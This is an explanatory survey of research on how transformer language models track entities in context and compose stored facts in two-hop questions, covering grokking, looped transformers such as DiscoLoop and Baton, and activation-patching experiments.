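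To test whether the model uses this copy, they replaced activations with those from a text in which the traits were different. Replacing them at the words about Alice changed the answer to "Is anyone tall?", but replacing them at the words about Bob had virtually no effect. In another experiment, however, changing the stored name of the previous character changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?". The model therefore uses the information at this location for one kind of question but not another, which the probe's accuracy could not have revealed.

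Probes are more useful for finding where to intervene and for comparing hypotheses. Tang and colleagues tested whether a model keeps an up-to-date list of what is in every box. At the last token before the answer, probes identified the contents of the box in the question with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the locations of all the mentioned objects were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% by chance. This suggests the model gathers the relevant facts only after the question is given. A different kind of probe might still find a complete list, since these probes could detect only information stored in a simple linear form.

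Failed interventions are similarly inconclusive. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies two boxes swapping contents, warns that edits along a single average direction can miss information that is nonlinear or spread over several parts of the activations. A successful edit shows that changing the edited part of the state is enough to change the answer, but the model may also have other ways to reach that answer.

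Newer models may also have mechanisms for keeping objects apart that these experiments missed. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences in which one word has two connections, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked who prepares or consumes what, and several much larger models often made errors. Most models were nearly perfect when each connection had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually handled the combined sentences correctly, but the interventions described above used only open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

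## Whether a fact learned once can be used at every step of reasoning

Language models also have to combine facts stored in their weights during training. Suppose a network has learned "Alice's spouse is Bob" and "Bob lives in Lima" from separate sentences. To answer the two-hop question "Where does Alice's spouse live?", it has to identify Bob, who isn't named in the question, and then look up where he lives. Researchers call Bob the bridge. The network has to answer without writing "Bob" down first.

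A database can store a fact once and look it up whenever a question requires it. This is harder for an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights and processes a token only once. Early layers can answer "Where does Bob live?" because the question names Bob. But if a two-hop question requires early layers to identify Bob first, later layers have to retrieve the fact that he lives in Lima. A network that learned this fact from direct questions may have stored it only in early layers, which have already run by then. To answer both kinds of question, the network has to store the fact twice. An image network without shared weights has a similar problem, except that it learns copies of the same filter at different positions rather than in different layers.

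### Facts that never took part in a combination

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this on an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts individually and on two-hop examples that combined only 95% of the facts. The other 2,000 facts were isolated, meaning that they were never combined during training. The main experiment used 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts that were combined.

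The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions about practised facts never exceeded 9.2%, but it became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay in generalisation by how much the network has to store. To memorise everything, it must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. To work the answers out, it must store one copy of every fact in the lower layers and a second copy of the practised facts in the upper layers, at most 78,000 items in total. Training slowly moves the network towards the smaller solution, partly because weight decay pushes weights towards zero. More two-hop examples per fact increase the storage that memorising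 requires, and they sped up generalisation, whereas adding entities at the same ratio did not.

This solution does not require the network to store isolated facts in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues examined the network's activations and found that the lower layers still identified the bridge in questions about isolated facts, so the failure came afterwards.

A comparison task supports this explanation. To decide whether Alice is older than Bob, a network can look up both ages at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough. The same kind of transformer learned to compare entities correctly even when both ages were isolated facts.

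Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer whose upper four layers had the same weights as its lower four. With 12.6 two-hop examples per practised fact, it learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones.

### Why the second fact is the obstacle

A "looped" transformer runs the same layers more than once, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with one that runs four layers twice. They used the design with 7.2 two-hop examples per fact and added questions that combine a practised fact with an isolated one.

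| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | About 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | About 0% | 84% |

The ordinary transformer can use an isolated fact in the first step but not in the second. An appendix gives lower figures for the looped transformer (80% when only the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are), so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

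Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. In the ordinary network, the answer to a single-fact question is already present by layer 5, and the remaining layers convert it into an output by a nearly linear calculation. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on these questions, but blocking attention to the bridge in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Training on single facts therefore teaches the upper layers only to pass on an answer, not to do the lookup that two-hop questions require.

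To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on isolated facts, in the form of activations taken from layer 5. It included no two-hop questions about these facts, but accuracy on the questions the model had previously got wrong rose substantially. This is better evidence than the measurements alone, because supplying what was supposedly missing largely fixed the failure.

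They also tried looped transformers with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, each with the same weights in its upper and lower halves. The 4-layer network was unstable and answered about 10% of questions with two isolated facts. Deeper networks learned faster and generalised better, but they also have more parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether depth itself helps. On sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, two looped designs answered 66% and 62% of questions with two isolated facts.

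### More passes and longer chains

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) also used 273,600 two-hop examples and 40,000 facts. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers never learned to combine isolated facts. A four-layer block learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs when looped twice and about 2,000 when looped four times. The looped network first memorised its training examples, then answered new questions about practised facts, and finally combined isolated ones.

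Looped networks can also run for more passes after training than during it. Kohli and colleagues trained networks on questions that chain together up to 12 facts. One network, trained with eight passes, could answer questions that chain up to 19 facts when run for more passes. Too many passes lowered accuracy, a problem they call overthinking.

An earlier version of this experiment seemed much more impressive, because networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well on chains of 80. But accuracy alone hadn't shown whether the networks were composing the facts or using a shortcut. When Kohli and colleagues replaced activations at different points in the chain, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. This shortcut works when chains merge, which happens when several entities lead to the same one. If everybody in a town goes to one of three dentists, and all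 three rent from the same landlord, "the landlord of the dentist of" has the same answer for everyone, so a network can learn it without following the chain. In the final version, no relation leads two entities to the same one, so chains can't merge.

### A bridge that the next pass cannot read

A looped network can look up the same stored fact in every pass, but each pass must also be able to use the previous one's result. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates these requirements with two artificial worlds, which have 500 different entities each but share the same 50 relations. Training included all 5,000 facts from each world, plus 10,000 two-hop examples from the first world only.

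A plain looped transformer with two passes correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world and 8.3% about the second. The network recalled each individual fact in one pass, so missing facts could not explain the difference. After the first pass of a two-hop question, it also gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds.

However, the activation that contained the bridge was quite different from the bridge's input embedding. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

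A network can assign the bridge a probability close to 1 despite such a low cosine. Suppose an activation has a component of 15 along Bob's embedding, which has length 1, and a component of 48 in a direction that affects no word's score. The cosine is then 15/√(15² + 48²), or about 0.3. If the other thousand or so words all have a score of zero, the output layer still gives Bob a probability above 99.9%. The next pass receives both components, including the larger one that had no effect on this probability.

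To test whether this mismatch mattered, Fu and colleagues mixed the bridge's embedding into the activation between passes, without retraining. A mixture with 10% of the embedding raised accuracy in the second world from 8.3% to 25.9%, and an equal mixture brought accuracy close to 100% in both worlds.

Their new design, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into the network. Between passes, it converts the prediction at each position into an embedding and adds it to the activation *h*:

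new h = h + α · norm(Σ p(v) e(v))

Here p(v) is the predicted probability of word *v*, e(v) is its embedding, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the network gives Bob 90% and Carol 10%, the sum is 0.9 times Bob's embedding plus 0.1 times Carol's. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy in both worlds, and about 95% in the second world when the facts were written as English sentences.

Fu and colleagues also trained language models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. The gain is small, and the benchmarks don't isolate two-hop reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the correction improves composition in ordinary language.

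### When looping is not enough

In a November paper, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that these successes depend on the details of training. They used the same two-world design, with facts written as short sentences. With two two-hop sentences per practised fact, none of the three models tested (an ordinary transformer, a plain looped transformer and DiscoLoop) ever answered more than 1.2% of questions about the second world correctly. With four two-hop sentences per fact and training only on answers, the plain looped transformer correctly answered every new question about the first world, but still almost none about the second.

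| Network with shared layers | Two-hop examples per practised fact | Combining two isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | Learned slowly |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | Learned |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.2 | 60% to 84% |
| Fu and colleagues, without DiscoLoop | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen, plain loop | 2 | At most 1.2% |
| Zhang and Chen, plain loop | 4 | At most 7.2% |

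Zhang and Chen give the ratio for Kohli and colleagues as 6.8 because they divide by all the facts, including the isolated ones.

Besides the ratio, these experiments differ in which entities serve as bridges during training. In the 2,000-entity world, an entity has on average one isolated fact among its twenty, so nearly every entity serves as a bridge through its other facts, whereas in the two-world design no entity from the second world does. The failures could come from too few examples, from no practice using second-world entities as bridges, or from both. An experiment with two separate worlds and seven or more examples per fact would help distinguish these explanations.

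Zhang and Chen also could not reproduce DiscoLoop's success, even in its original format. In their runs, the first pass memorised the answers to the two-hop training questions. DiscoLoop then fed each answer back to the position where the network had to give it, and the second pass copied it instead of using the bridge. When they switched off the feedback only at that position, two runs reached 97% and 100% in the second world. They don't know which unreported setting let the original runs avoid the shortcut.

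They also built their own family of looped networks, called Baton. From its design and from the failures they observed, they arrived at three conditions that should help a network combine facts about entities that never served as bridges in training:

- Both steps use the calculation that answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge reaches the second step as an embedding.
- The answer position can't read an embedding of its own answer from the first pass.

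The version that worked best under both kinds of training averaged 99% accuracy in the second world at the end of training when it was trained only to predict answers. Zhang and Chen then passed on the activation itself, rescaled but not converted into an embedding. Accuracy in the second world fell to 2%, as they had predicted, although the first pass still identified the bridge for at least 99.9% of those questions. Accuracy in the first world was still 92%. The network had learned to read the activations only for bridges it had practised with.

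Sharing weights across depth therefore removes one obstacle, but the intermediate result must also be in a form that the shared layers can use. One way to ensure this is to convert the result explicitly into an embedding, but training alone may also produce a usable form. In the looped transformer of Zhang and colleagues, which had no explicit conversion, the cosine similarity between the bridge's activation and its embedding was 0.68 at the end of the first pass, compared with 0.35 at the same depth in the ordinary transformer.

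Most of the two-hop experiments described so far trained networks to predict only the final word of each sentence, but language models learn to predict every word. When Zhang and Chen trained the same version of Baton on every word, its accuracy in the second world peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. It still recalled the single facts, and the first step usually still found the bridge, so the drop came from the second step. Their further tests suggest that part of the problem is having to predict which relation follows a phrase such as "Alice's spouse's". Removing that prediction raised the peak and delayed the decline, but accuracy still fell under ordinary training.

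### Looping in a pretrained language model

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) studies two pretrained looped language models from the Ouro family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Each model runs its whole stack of layers four times and can give an answer after each pass. Mu and Wang put facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue" in the prompt, then asked what colour was in Bob's box. Their experiments therefore test how a model uses its passes, not whether it can reach facts stored in its weights.

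| Two-hop accuracy | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 58.3% | 65.3% |
| After three passes | 93.8% | 99.5% |

Guessing among the four possible colours would be right 25% of the time. Both models answered at least 95.5% of one-step questions correctly after a single pass, so the later passes mainly helped them combine facts.

To find out what changes between passes, Mu and Wang transplanted attention queries, which determine what a token attends to. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced the first pass's queries with the third's, layer by layer. Of the questions that a model got wrong after one pass and right after three, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. Queries from a different question gave results close to guessing. In a separate test, transplanting the representations of the relevant facts corrected only 26% and 33%. However,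 preventing the later passes from updating part of those representations removed the benefit of looping, so the queries do not fully explain that benefit.

In another test, the queries came from a text in which the same person had a different box. The models named the colour of that box in the text they were reading in 45% and 48% of cases, and the answer from the other text in 13% and 8%. The transplanted queries therefore pointed to the bridge, the box, more often than to a finished answer. In the larger model, another 35% of answers matched the place in the list of the other text's answer, which resembles the addresses models use to keep facts in a text apart.

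The results were weaker for questions based on Wikipedia-style passages. In the larger model, the transplant corrected 34% of such errors, compared with 19% when the queries came from another question. The transplanted queries also did not clearly redirect that model to a different bridge. In the smaller model, the transplant had no clear effect, although looping raised accuracy on these questions from 78% to 93%. The mechanism found in the artificial texts may therefore explain only part of what looping does in natural language.

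### From small worlds to large models

Most of these experiments use a few sentence patterns, a separate token for each entity, and thousands of repetitions of each fact. Kohli and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over directly to large models.

In an ordinary transformer of any size, a late layer can't use a fact stored only in the weights of earlier layers unless those layers have already retrieved it. Whether this limitation causes errors depends on the training data. Text about a famous person may mention the same fact in many combinations, which can lead a model to store it at several depths. Rare or newly learned facts should cause more errors. This fits a 2024 study by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans, which Kohli and colleagues describe. Language models fine-tuned on made-up facts could combine two of them only if both appeared in the same training document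 or prompt. They could also combine a made-up fact with a real one from their original training.

A model that writes out its reasoning can use facts stored in its early layers at later steps. Once it has written "Bob", the name enters the network as an ordinary embedding and passes through every layer, including the early ones that store where Bob lives. Accuracy with written reasoning therefore doesn't show whether a model can combine the same facts in a single pass.

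Duplicate copies also make facts harder to correct, and Wang and colleagues link this redundancy to the difficulty of spreading an update through a model. If Bob moves to Quito and an edit changes only the copy in the early layers, the model could answer correctly when asked where Bob lives but still place Alice's spouse in Lima.
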